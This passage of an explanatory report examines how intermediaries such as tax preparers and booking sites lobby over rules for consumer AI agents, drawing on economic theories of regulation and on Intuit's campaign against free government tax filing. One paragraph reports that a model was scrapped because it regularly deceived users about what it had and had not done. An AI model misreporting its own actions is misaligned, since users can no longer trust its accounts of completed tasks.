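# How intermediary businesses shape the rules for AI agents that could replace them

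## What intermediaries sell and what AI agents change

An intermediary is a business that earns money by standing between people and the service, seller or authority they want to reach. Tax preparers stand between taxpayers and the tax office, and booking sites between travellers and hotels. Banks, brokers, and the firms that file company paperwork with state governments are also intermediaries. People pay them largely because of friction, meaning the time, effort, knowledge or permission that a task requires.

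Intermediaries earn some of their income from help that people would pay for even if filing and booking were easy. A good accountant exercises judgement and answers for mistakes, and a good travel agent rebooks a stranded customer at midnight. It is hard to know in advance how much income intermediaries would keep without the friction, and they have an obvious reason to avoid finding out.

AI agents are now forcing it on them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking, buying or filing, rather than only giving advice. A chatbot that explains a tax form still leaves the user to fill it in, and the user may well pay someone to do that. *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, draws much the same distinction between chatbots, which converse and complete limited tasks, and agents, which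 keep working after the first instruction and move between tools and applications. The industry has no settled definition. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act describes systems that "perceive and act upon their environment, with a degree of autonomy".

Most of the evidence on how intermediaries influence the rules for AI agents comes from the United States, partly because American law makes lobbyists report what they spend.

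### Three sources of friction

Some friction comes from complicated rules, such as those for income tax. A waiter might have two jobs, a child who lives with him for half the year, and a little income from selling furniture online. He has all the numbers he needs, but he doesn't know which credits he can claim or which forms go with them. A tax preparer sells him that knowledge.

Travel is different because the product is easy to understand, but information about it is scattered. Fares for a flight from Denver to Lisbon are spread across a dozen websites, change during the day, and don't all include a suitcase, so booking sites sell the service of searching through them.

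Some intermediaries also sell access to systems that admit only approved parties. Most American homes for sale appear in a multiple listing service, a shared local database from which public property sites draw their listings. Only member brokers can add a listing, even though the owner knows the house better than any broker does and could type in the details in ten minutes. Some brokers will make the entry for a flat fee and do little else, so their fee is close to the price of access alone.

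Better AI makes it easier to deal with complicated rules and scattered information. A model can work through the tax instructions, and software can open forty fare pages while a person reads one. But an agent with a perfect grasp of property law still cannot enter a database that rejects its login. As agents improve, more of what an intermediary can charge for therefore depends on permission to access systems and data, and the people who write the rules about that permission can be lobbied.

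Many intermediaries make money from more than one source. In tax, for instance, one source is restricted access, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, accepts electronic returns only from transmitters it has approved.

### A fee, a commission and an upsell

Suppose a traveller, Maria, books three nights in a Lisbon hotel at $200 a night through a website. The site charges her a $35 booking fee. The hotel pays the site a 15% commission, or $90, which Maria never sees. Just before payment, the site offers her flexible cancellation for $45, and she accepts because she wants to be finished. The site has made $170 on a $600 stay.

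Now Maria gives an agent her dates and budget. The agent compares hotels and books on the chosen hotel's own website. Maria avoids the $35 fee because she doesn't use the booking site. The hotel avoids the $90 commission because it takes the booking directly, and it can keep the money or pass some of it on as a lower price. Maria also avoids the $45 upsell, which depended on catching a tired person at the right moment, because an agent instructed to buy a room has no reason to add anything else. Maria is $80 better off, the hotel has up to $90 more, and the booking site loses all $170.

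This optimistic account assumes that the hotel's website doesn't block the agent, that the agent books the right room on the right night, and that the agent's developer takes no cut. All three assumptions are doubtful in late 2026.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

Three AI developers made large consumer launches in September 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that acts proactively to help people meet their goals. Manus released Cue on 28 September, and OpenAI released Dots the next day.

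*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel. It is free, but consumers pay for heavier use or more advanced models. People use it mostly for shopping, and the average purchase exceeds $200. Demand in the first week was so high that Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits. Muse has since become available in the European Union, where Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps.

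Dots work inside ChatGPT and do similar things, within whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's examples in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are close to the ordinary business of intermediaries. A Dot notices a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, watches several websites for a suitable apartment, and finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It then checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, and American subscribers can approve purchases through a built-in wallet.

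The smaller products vary mostly in how much of an identity they give the agent. A Chinese comparison, 爱范儿's *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), describes Cue agents that each have an email address, a phone number and a wallet, and can pay within a budget the user sets. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, gives each agent its own virtual computer. The startup Instinct sells a personal agent that people reach by text message. In *Claude Duet vs. ChatGPT Dots*, Bonifacic (2026) compares another of these products, Claude Duet, with OpenAI's and finds both capable in their own ways.

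Muse has the clearest usage figures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent and that a quarter of them used it daily, or roughly 2.5 million people. Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) reports that the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated the same number of daily users for 16 October. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing more than 3 million weekly users a few weeks after launch, counting only people who had given the agent at least one prompt.

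The 10 million figure counts people who tried Muse, but far fewer use it on a given day, roughly one American adult in a hundred. Meta also bought a good deal of that attention. Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October promoted Muse. Still, 23% of American users remained after two weeks, against an average of 16% for rival AI apps, which is harder to explain by advertising alone.

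An agent's price matters as much as its popularity, because it determines which fees the agent can undercut. In early November, Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, asked whether computing costs would kill the whole category. A month later, OpenAI moved Dots from a plan starting at $100 a month to one costing $20, crediting more efficient models. By OpenAI's measure, one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, handles harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the model Dots launched with (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In the invented example, the $80 Maria saved on one hotel booking would cover four months of Dots at the December price, but less than one month at the September price.

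Agents are weaker on reliability. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI launched Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The article also describes a more successful test, in which the journalist Casey Newton's Dot helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget papers. The Dot did the customer's part of the work, and the broker still had a policy to sell. But a person who files taxes through an agent needs to know that the return was actually submitted, so intermediaries who want a human to check the work are responding to a real problem.

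### Four levers

An intermediary can respond to agents by lowering its prices or improving its service. It can also try to influence the rules, or its own position under them, in four main ways.

One way intermediaries can protect their business is to stop a public alternative. A government can remove friction itself by offering a simple free service, as the IRS did with Direct File, its tax filing service in 2024 and 2025. Such a service threatens tax preparers whether or not AI is involved, and it could also let AI agents file returns without going through a private firm.

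Intermediaries can keep agents out through access rules, which are laws, contract terms or technical standards that decide whether an agent may enter a website, account or data system. A bank might let outside software read a customer's account only through companies it has approved, or a website's terms might forbid automated visitors. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explains that sites block agents for security, because their filters mistake an agent for a program that harvests data, or on purpose. These reasons look the same to a user whose agent has just failed, so a site's motive is hard to judge from outside.

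A legislature or professional regulator can create a barrier to AI agents where none exists. A licensing rule reserves a task for people or firms with an official licence, and a human sign-off requirement makes a qualified person review or approve the work before it counts. An agent might then do nearly all of the work while the client still pays for the sign-off. Whether the sign-off is worth the money depends on how often the reviewer catches a real error, which will differ between wills, prescriptions and change-of-address forms.

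An intermediary's remaining option is to supply the agent itself. A tax software firm or booking site can put an agent inside its own product and keep its existing customers, licences and connections. This doesn't require a ban, but it gives the firm a reason to favour rules that admit its own agent and exclude the rest. Hogan Lovells warns platforms about one version of this, in which a platform encourages outside developers to connect, introduces a competing AI service, and then shuts those developers out.

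### Sellers with something to defend, and a new middleman

Airlines and retailers that sell from their own websites are not intermediaries in the sense above, because the customer wants to reach them, but they have a similar interest. A shopper who browses sees advertisements, recommendations and loyalty offers, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item skips them. Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks of its launch. Amazon's lawsuit over another company's shopping agent and United Airlines' ban on agents come from the same concern. Amazon is a mixed case, because it also hosts other merchants and takes a share of their sales. Even Maria's hotel, which was delighted to save the commission, might be less happy with an agent that ignores its breakfast package.

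The agent's developer also fits the definition of an intermediary. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. If that fee were 5%, a made-up figure for illustration, Maria's hotel would pay $30 of the $90 it had saved. Steering is the larger worry for sellers because, as Osmonbekov points out, Meta would gain influence over which sellers people find at all. OpenAI charges Dots users a subscription, so it has less reason to favour one shop over another, at least while subscriptions fund the product.

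Meta is also working with Shopify, Walmart and other partners on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a customer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects that agents will eventually stop clicking through websites as people do, but concedes that adoption of the standard will be uneven because businesses are wary of losing their customer relationships. Such a protocol would be an access rule written partly by an agent developer.

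European regulators have begun to ask whether AI agents belong under laws written for earlier middlemen. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms, already covers virtual assistants, defined partly by the access they give to other services. It is unclear whether the act covers agents. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission is considering whether to treat some AI services as virtual assistants or add a new category for them, and it has started asking platforms how many people use their AI assistants.

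## Why a small industry can keep a rule that costs everyone else

A rule that kept AI agents out of tax filing or home listings would cost many people a little money each and save a few firms a lot. Economists have spent sixty years explaining why the smaller group often wins such contests, even in a democracy. Most of them had tariffs, trucks and factories in mind, but their reasoning applies fairly well to software.

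### Few winners, many payers

The central argument of *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the American economist Mancur Olson (1965), is that people with a shared interest won't necessarily act on it. Suppose a rule moves $10 a year from each of ten million people to five firms, so that each firm gains $20 million a year. Defending the rule takes a campaign costing $1 million. Any one of the firms would pay for the whole campaign and still come out far ahead. Each of the ten million people would gain only $10 a year from repeal. Each can also see that repeal will succeed or fail without them, and that if it succeeds they will get their $10 anyway. So they all wait for somebody else to do the work, even if they all know about the rule and resent it.

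A group can overcome free riding with selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to members who contribute. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) notes that small groups can also use such incentives, and describes the typical result as the "exploitation of the great by the small". For example, an association of brokers that runs a listing database could require brokers to pay dues for access, so even those with no interest in politics would help fund its lobbying. Home sellers can't raise money this way because they have no database to withhold from those who don't pay.

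Olson explained which groups organise, and George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked what organised groups want from the state. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good with supply and demand. He argued that industries and occupations want to use public power to raise their incomes, and that the political process lets fairly small groups do so. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, quote his central claim that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

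A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, so Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on entry and curbs on substitutes. His example was butter producers, who would like the government to suppress margarine. An AI agent that files tax returns is a similar substitute for a tax preparer. Stigler also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were a new rival to the railways. Limits tended to be tighter in states where railways carried freight only short distances, over which trucks competed best.

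ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) grants that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Stigler's theory also does not easily explain why industries lose as often as they do, because if small groups could simply acquire regulation, every trade should be protected from competition.

### The price of a politician's consent

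Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put a limit on what industries can get by giving politicians something to lose. In the model of Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in its final form in 1994, each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then picks the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

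G = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) + a × W

- G is the government's own payoff.
- C₁ to Cₙ are the contributions from the n organised industries, and each depends on the policy the government picks.
- W is the total welfare of all voters, in dollars, including the voters who own the industries.
- a is a number, zero or higher, for how much the government values a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions.

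Suppose a rule costs customers $150 million and raises an industry's profits by $100 million, so W falls by $50 million. If a is 1, the government needs at least $50 million in contributions to accept the rule, and the industry will pay that for a gain of $100 million. If a is 3, the government needs at least $150 million, which is more than the industry would gain, so it won't pay. In general, an industry with no organised opponent can buy a rule only when its gain is larger than a times the fall in W. The price depends on what the government gives up, not on how much the rule is worth to the industry.

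Grossman and Helpman, like Stigler, found a reason for industries to avoid the most efficient form of government help. If the government could hand out money cheaply, every lobby would bid for it and end up paying more.

The model has done reasonably well against data. Economists who fitted it to data on American trade protection in 1983 found that it got the pattern broadly right, but that welfare weighed many times more than contributions. Some industries without a lobby also received protection, which the model doesn't explain. If a is high, industries should win mainly where a rule wastes little compared with the money it transfers. This is bad for intermediaries, because a ban on agents should become politically harder to win as the agents improve. Banning a clumsy agent wastes almost nothing, since few people would have used it, but banning one that does the job well at almost no cost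 wastes all the labour that firms and customers go on putting into the task.

### Incumbents and new technology

Intermediaries face a threat closer to replacement than to the competition from other steelmakers that a steel tariff limits. Two further lines of research deal with that kind of threat.

*Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models a society that votes on whether to allow new technology. People invest in skills specific to one technology and earn well from them. A better technology would make those skills worthless, so the people who hold them vote to prohibit it, and for a long time they have enough influence to win. Innovation returns only as these incumbents leave the economy. The innovators who replace them then have their own skills to protect, which produces a long cycle of stagnation and growth. Voters in the model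 correctly forecast how today's policy will affect later prices and votes, and this foresight is why the incumbents block the technology.

If that is right, protection delays an industry's decline but eventually ends. But licensed professions train new members every year, and a 28-year-old who has just paid for a qualification has more to lose than a 63-year-old colleague. A profession that keeps recruiting may therefore fade more slowly than the model implies. The model also fits AI developers, since a firm that wins the market for personal agents will have its own position to defend.

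Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that groups block change when it threatens their power, not merely their income. A group that holds power and would lose only money can let the technology in and tax the gains, which leaves it no worse off. Their *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) works out when elites block development. Elites rarely do so if political competition is strong, or if they are so entrenched that they have nothing to fear. They do so when competition is limited and their position is in danger. Higher political stakes make blocking more likely, and threats from abroad can make it less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to interpret why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while landed aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary held development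 back.

The argument about the Russian nobility fits tax preparers only loosely, but its point about compensation applies to them too. Suppose a state offers its filing agents ten years of payments in return for allowing software into the market. As their business shrinks, so do the dues that pay for their lobbyists, and by year four a new legislature could cancel the payments at little political risk. Filing agents who foresee this have good reason to refuse even a generous deal.

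### A break-even calculation

Olson's argument becomes more concrete with real figures. A firm that cares only about money should lobby for a rule when

revenue at risk × profit margin × change in probability > cost of lobbying

The change in probability is how much lobbying raises the firm's chance of getting its way. Nobody can observe this directly, but the other three terms give the smallest change that would make the lobbying worthwhile.

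Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, publishes most of the figures needed for the calculation. Intuit (2026) reports TurboTax revenue of $5.3 billion for the year to July 2026. It doesn't give a profit margin for TurboTax alone, but the company's overall operating margin was 27.4%. The quarterly figures in Legis1's *Intuit Ramps Up Lobbying Spend in First Quarter Amid Tax Law Implementation* (2026) add up to $3.8 million in federal lobbying spending for the year to March 2026.

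If all TurboTax revenue were at risk for one year, the profit at stake would be $5.3 billion × 27.4%, or about $1.45 billion. Intuit's $3.8 million in lobbying is 0.26% of that, so the lobbying pays for itself if it raises Intuit's chance of keeping the profit by about 0.26 percentage points, or one chance in 380.

No plausible rule would eliminate all of that revenue. TurboTax Live, which includes help from human experts, brings in 53% of it, and many of those customers would presumably still want an expert. The margin is also uncertain. Stock Analysis' *Intuit Inc. (INTU)* lists $5.76 billion of operating profit for Intuit's consumer business in fiscal 2025, or about 74% of that business's revenue. That overstates overall profitability because the company books some shared costs elsewhere, according to the *Segment Information* note in its accounts. It may still be closer to the right margin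 for this purpose, since a software firm saves very little when it loses a customer. The break-even point under different assumptions is as follows.

| Revenue at risk | Margin | Profit at risk | Break-even change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of TurboTax, $5.3 billion | 27.4% | $1.45 billion | 0.26 points |
| TurboTax without Live, $2.5 billion | 27.4% | $683 million | 0.56 points |
| A tenth of TurboTax, $530 million | 27.4% | $145 million | 2.6 points |
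| All of TurboTax, $5.3 billion | 74% | $3.9 billion | 0.10 points |

The cost figure is also rough, and could be too high or too low. Intuit's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter covers payments, cybersecurity and skilled immigration as well as tax, so only part of the $3.8 million went on tax filing. But the total leaves out campaign contributions and state lobbying, and Intuit also pays dues to trade associations, some of which do their own lobbying. How long a favourable rule lasts matters more than these errors. If it lasts five years, the break-even change falls to about a fifth of the figures in the table.

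Intuit's $5.3 billion came from 39.0 million American returns, an average of about $136 each, counting the people who paid nothing. That is roughly the most an average customer could gain each year from a free service that was just as good. If a customer values an hour at $20 and spends one writing to Congress, the letter is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a free service by about 15 percentage points. A realistic increase might be one in a million, which makes the letter worth about a hundredth of a cent.

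If every TurboTax customer gave ten cents, they would raise $3.9 million and outspend Intuit. Nobody has a way to collect the ten cents.

Customers may soon have less to gain from a public alternative. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax* that Intuit is relaunching a second product with free federal filing and a flat $15 charge for a state return, however complicated the customer's taxes are. Someone who switches to it and files in one state would save at most $15 with a public alternative, so they would lose money on that $20 letter even if it were certain to work.

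### If lobbying pays so well, why is there so little of it?

The figures above raise the question of why Intuit doesn't spend more on lobbying. If $3.8 million raised its chances of success by just one percentage point, with all of TurboTax at risk, the spending would earn an expected $14.5 million. Investors would put much more money into anything else with a return like that, yet Intuit spends less than 0.02 per cent of its revenue on federal lobbying.

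The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about campaign contributions in the early 1970s, and *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) argues that contributions mostly don't buy policy. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that only one study in four supported the popular belief that contributions buy legislators' votes. Once they allowed for lasting differences between legislators and between constituencies, they found little relationship between money and votes. A legislator from a farming district votes for farm subsidies and gets money from farmers, but would probably vote the same way without it. Contributions also rise with income, as spending on ordinary consumer goods does, and as a share of the economy they had not grown appreciably in over a century. Ansolabehere and colleagues think people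 give to politics much as they give to other causes they enjoy taking part in, and that the harder question is why organised interests give at all.

This is a serious objection to any theory in which firms buy rules. It is most serious for Grossman and Helpman's model, where contributions are the only source of influence. There are several replies.

Lobbying differs from campaign contributions. Intuit spent its $3.8 million on in-house lobbying by a disclosed federal team of seven people. A legislator's office that covers a dozen subjects may rely on such people to explain how a tax form works, and their explanations could affect a bill's wording without changing anyone's vote. Votes are also a poor measure of influence on issues that get little public attention, because an industry can block a bill entirely by persuading a committee never to schedule it, which leaves no vote to count.

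Another reply is that a firm can earn a huge return on a small lobbying budget and still be right not to double it, because the next dollar may earn much less than the average dollar. The first few lobbyists make sure that the relevant committees hear the firm's case, and an eighth lobbyist would repeat it.

Spending can also be low in Grossman and Helpman's model, because the price of a rule depends on what the politician gives up by supporting it. If the rule does little net harm and nobody has organised against it, the politician gives up very little, and an industry can get a rule worth a billion dollars for little money. Olson's argument also applies within the industry. Each tax software firm would like its rivals to pay for the lobbying, so the firms may together spend less than would serve their shared interest.

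The strongest reply seems to be that lobbying differs from contributions, because the objection rests on evidence about contributions and votes. None of the replies proves that lobbying works, though. A firm with $21.4 billion in revenue can keep seven lobbyists out of habit or as cheap insurance, and a break-even point of a quarter of a percentage point is so low that the spending would look sensible whether or not it worked. The calculation explains why intermediaries will contest nearly every change to their rules, but it doesn't show how often they win.

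### Bootleggers and Baptists

Self-interested industries often have sincere allies, but the theories so far include only the industry and a loosely organised public. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed these alliances after he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes worried that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

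Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this in 1983 using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they believe drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers have a financial motive to keep the law in place for good.

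In Yandle's account, regulators also have interests. They want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement simple and stay out of trouble with legislators, so they prefer uniform rules, even wasteful ones. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much at a much lower cost. A rule that no software may log in, or that a licensed human must sign every form, similarly appeals to officials because checking compliance is far easier than judging whether a particular agent is any good.

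Yandle expected such coalitions to last, because whoever won the rule had paid for it and would fight to keep it. But he also listed things that can break them, including changes in technology and new information about who bears the costs. New technology can give the protected firm a reason to oppose the rule. Microwave, computer and satellite links opened up markets that regulation barred AT&T from entering, which made its protected monopoly somewhat less attractive. An intermediary that wants to sell its own AI agent could similarly come to oppose a rule requiring human review.

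The theory has limits, and Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later called it "perhaps novel but crude". Nearly every rule helps somebody, so it is too easy to find a bootlegger behind any of them. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, adds from experience in several US administrations that which moral arguments win varies dramatically from one administration to the next. The same ban on agents might be justified as consumer protection under one president and as fraud prevention under another. Baptists can also be right, since unsafe agents could do real damage in tax, medicine or banking, even if incumbents profit from preventing it.

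### Telling a protective rule from a safety rule

A protective rule is one whose main effect is to shield existing firms from competition, whatever reason its supporters give. Since the supporters' reasons can't settle the matter, it helps to ask four more specific questions:

1. Who asked for the rule?
2. Does it bind incumbents too?
3. Could an agent pass it by performing well?
4. What harm has anyone shown?

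Suppose a state requires a licensed registration agent to approve every car registration that software submits. The bill deserves a harder look if the association of registration agents drafted it, and years of requests from fraud investigators would count in its favour. A rule's origin is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the people who know most about a trade's dangers usually work in it. The origin can also be hard to establish. Intuit's *Lobbying Report*, for example, lists "regulation of tax return preparers" as a subject but doesn't show which side the company took.

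It is easier to check whether the rule binds incumbents. If the problem is mistakes in registrations, a clerk's mistakes matter as much as a program's, and a real safety rule would require audits of both. An exemption for firms already in the business suggests that the rule isn't really about safety. A rule that applies to everyone can also burden some firms more than others. If every firm must post a $1 million bond, a large firm can do so easily, but a new one may not be able to.

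The car registration rule does worst on performance, because it would exclude even an AI agent that never made a mistake. The state could instead have let software qualify by checking the owner's identity and making fewer errors than licensed agents on a sample of past forms. There can be innocent reasons for not doing this. Testing costs money, regulators like simple rules, and a licensed person can lose the licence or be sued when something goes wrong. But the state could get much of that accountability by making the software's developer carry insurance and pay for errors, and a legislature that refuses even to consider this is probably protecting someone from competition.

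Evidence of harm should compare AI agents with the people they would replace. If an AI agent botches twenty registrations and licensed human agents botch thirty in the same number of forms, the AI agent is doing better. With a new technology there may be no evidence at all, and it would be unreasonable to require a record of harm before allowing any precaution. A state can instead run a trial and put an end date on the restriction, so that its supporters have to provide figures to renew it. The state should wait longer when a mistake may be permanent, as when a patient takes the wrong drug, than when it can be corrected, as when a car is wrongly registered.

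## Tax preparers and the free government alternative

American tax preparers have spent almost thirty years trying to keep the government from offering free online filing. Their campaign is unusually well documented because reporters obtained internal records and federal auditors examined the results. AI agents play almost no part in it because the competing service was an ordinary government website.

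### The promise not to compete

In 1998 Intuit hired Bernie McKay, a former AT&T lobbyist, to run its corporate affairs. According to a 2019 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, McKay concentrated on stopping "encroachment", Intuit's word for any government attempt to make tax filing easier. Also in 1998, Congress passed a law that overhauled the IRS and set a target of 80% electronic filing by 2007. In *Digital Government, Public-Private Partnerships, and Administrative Burdens*, Moynihan credits Intuit with a clause in that law directing the IRS to "cooperate with and encourage" private firms.

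The first serious threat to tax preparers came from the George W. Bush administration, which chose free online filing as one of its digital government projects. Mark Forman, the official in charge, thought it would cost little and help tens of millions of people. Eight of Bush's fellow Republicans in the House, led by the member from TurboTax's home district, objected that the government had no reason to compete with an established industry. Charles Rossotti, who ran the IRS, expected that millions of users would have questions about the software and that Congress would never pay for enough staff to answer them. His fear was reasonable, since the agency had already shrunk from about 117,000 employees in 1992 to 98,000 in 1998.

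The IRS and a group of tax software firms, the Free File Alliance, signed the Free File agreement in October 2002. The firms would offer free federal returns to at least 60% of taxpayers, and the IRS promised that it "will not compete" with them. Each firm had to cover only 10% of taxpayers and could choose them by age, income or state. Firms could also charge for state returns and sell loans. The IRS had to list the free offers on only one page of its website.

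Free File cost the government almost nothing and let some people file their tax returns for free. But the government's promise not to offer its own filing service would have kept such a service out no matter how well it worked, which is one sign that a rule protects existing businesses.

In 2004 TaxAct, a small competitor, threatened the arrangement by offering free federal filing to everyone. Intuit and H&R Block, the second-largest firm, matched the offer, and about five million people used Free File in 2005. TaxAct's president later testified that Intuit had asked the other firms to restrict their offers. Meanwhile, the IRS asked the Justice Department whether it could bar firms from offering free filing to everyone. The department replied that the firms would probably be fixing prices if they agreed on such a limit themselves, but that the IRS could lawfully impose one.

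The IRS then limited Free File to people earning $50,000 or less. An official explained to the alliance that growth in free filing "could cause many vendors to go out of business". Use of the program eventually fell to about half its 2005 level.

This is close to a pure case of Stigler's theory, since the industry got a public agency to agree to a restriction that antitrust law stopped firms from arranging privately. The IRS probably had its own reasons too, because it was under orders to move people off paper and depended on these firms to do it.

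### Returns that the IRS could fill in

Even people who use free software have to type in numbers, most of which the IRS already has because employers, banks and public bodies send it forms listing what they paid each person. To produce a pre-filled return, the IRS would take those amounts, assume that the person's marital status and dependants were the same as last year, calculate the tax and send out a draft. The taxpayer would then accept or correct it.

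The IRS would have the wages from both of the waiter's restaurant jobs and could copy his child's details from last year's return. It would probably miss the income from his furniture sales, and perhaps some of his tips, so he would have to add those.

Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Tax Filing*, tested how often such drafts would be correct, using a sample of 358,800 returns for 2019 weighted to represent all 157 million. They looked for 22 situations that would make a draft wrong, such as a new baby or income missing from the IRS's forms, and found none in about 48% of returns, or 75 million. They also calculated each person's tax from the IRS's own data and counted a draft as correct if it came within $100 of the tax on the real return. By this measure, 42% of drafts, or 66 million, were correct. With stricter or looser tolerances, the share ranged from 33% to 60%.

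Draft returns were most often right for people with simple finances. Between 60% and 80% were right for the lowest-earning tenth of taxpayers, but only 10% to 30% for the highest-earning tenth. About 80% were right for single people without dependants who had only wages, earned under $100,000 and claimed no unusual deductions or credits. Self-employment income caused the most failures. More than half of the returns that failed the first test had only one problem, so even a wrong draft could save most of the work.

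Goodman and colleagues treated every filed return as correct, although people make mistakes and sometimes cheat. They checked this assumption against random audits from 2014. When a taxpayer's reported wages differed from the employer's form, auditors corrected the taxpayer's figure about half the time, nearly always to match the form. The true success rate for simple returns may therefore be a few percentage points higher.

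Paid preparers completed 43% to 44% of the returns that the government could have drafted correctly, or roughly 30 million returns a year.

When the IRS's calculated tax was wrong, however, it was too high about two-thirds of the time, and the typical gap was $1,700. Someone who signed without reading could lose a lot of money. Employers and banks would also have to send their forms earlier, or the filing deadline would have to move. Goodman and colleagues could not establish whether the policy would be worth its cost, because the estimated benefit from each dollar of public money ranged from 44 cents to $18, depending on the assumptions.

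Tax agencies in 33 of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, fill in at least part of taxpayers' returns. Over 70% of Spanish taxpayers receive a completed return, and half of those returns need no changes. In Britain most people don't file, because employers withhold the right amount during the year. Such systems are easier to run where spouses are taxed separately and there are few deductions, so the task is harder in America than in Spain.

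From 2003 to 2005, California ran a pilot called ReadyReturn, mailing completed state tax returns to about 50,000 people a year. A fifth of them used the return, and those who did were happy with it. The state expanded the program each year until 2013 and then dropped it.

### What Intuit's documents recorded

Intuit tracked all such proposals. A confidential 2007 presentation to its board reviewed a decade of plans for IRS software or return-free filing and concluded, "All were stopped." That same year Barack Obama, then a presidential candidate, promised that the IRS would offer a simple pre-filled return.

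Intuit's lobbyists turned to Congress. An internal document described a plan to add a spending ban to the House's budget bills, and within a few years Congress had passed one that barred the IRS from using money "to provide to any person a proposed final return or statement". The ban rules out pre-filled returns, but apparently not software in which people enter their own numbers.

The documents also include a plan for 2014 and 2015 to buy advertisements for opinion pieces in African American and Latino media. The plan named women's and minority business groups that might support Free File. One of them, Women Impacting Public Policy, said it had received $70,000 from Intuit. In Yandle's terms, Intuit was recruiting its own Baptists. The groups may still have been sincere, and ProPublica could not establish whether Intuit had paid several other public defenders of Free File.

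Around the end of 2018, Intuit and H&R Block added code to their Free File pages that hid them from search engines such as Google. Intuit replied that it had increased its paid search advertising for Free File by nearly 80% and that more people were finding the programme through online search than the year before, but it refused to give the numbers.

ProPublica estimated that about 15 million paying TurboTax customers could have filed for free. That was probably too high, because the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) later counted 14.1 million such people across all the firms in the Free File program. Nine million of those people had not known about the program or how to reach it. Moynihan puts the industry's gain at about $1 billion.

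The articles had an immediate effect. In April 2019 Congress was about to pass a bill, with almost unanimous support, that would have made Free File permanent. It removed that provision after ProPublica's reports. Taxpayers were still no better organised, but reporters had done some of the work that Olson expected nobody to do. In December 2019 the IRS and the alliance amended their agreement to remove the IRS's promise not to compete and to forbid firms from hiding their free pages from search engines. H&R Block left Free File in 2020 and Intuit in 2021.

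In May 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all fifty states and the District of Columbia that it had steered people who qualified for free filing into paying. About 4.4 million customers were due an average of $32 each, and Intuit admitted no wrongdoing. By Moynihan's figure, the settlement was about a seventh of what the whole industry had gained in a single year, so it may not do much to deter a firm from doing the same again.

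### Direct File's two seasons

With the promise gone, Congress gave the IRS $15 million in 2022 to study running its own filing service. The IRS delivered the study in May 2023, and the Treasury asked for a trial the same day. The service, called Direct File, opened to the public in 12 states in March 2024. Users answered questions about their income and family, and Direct File filled in the form and sent it to the IRS. It handled wages, social security and the most common credits, but not self-employment income or itemised deductions.

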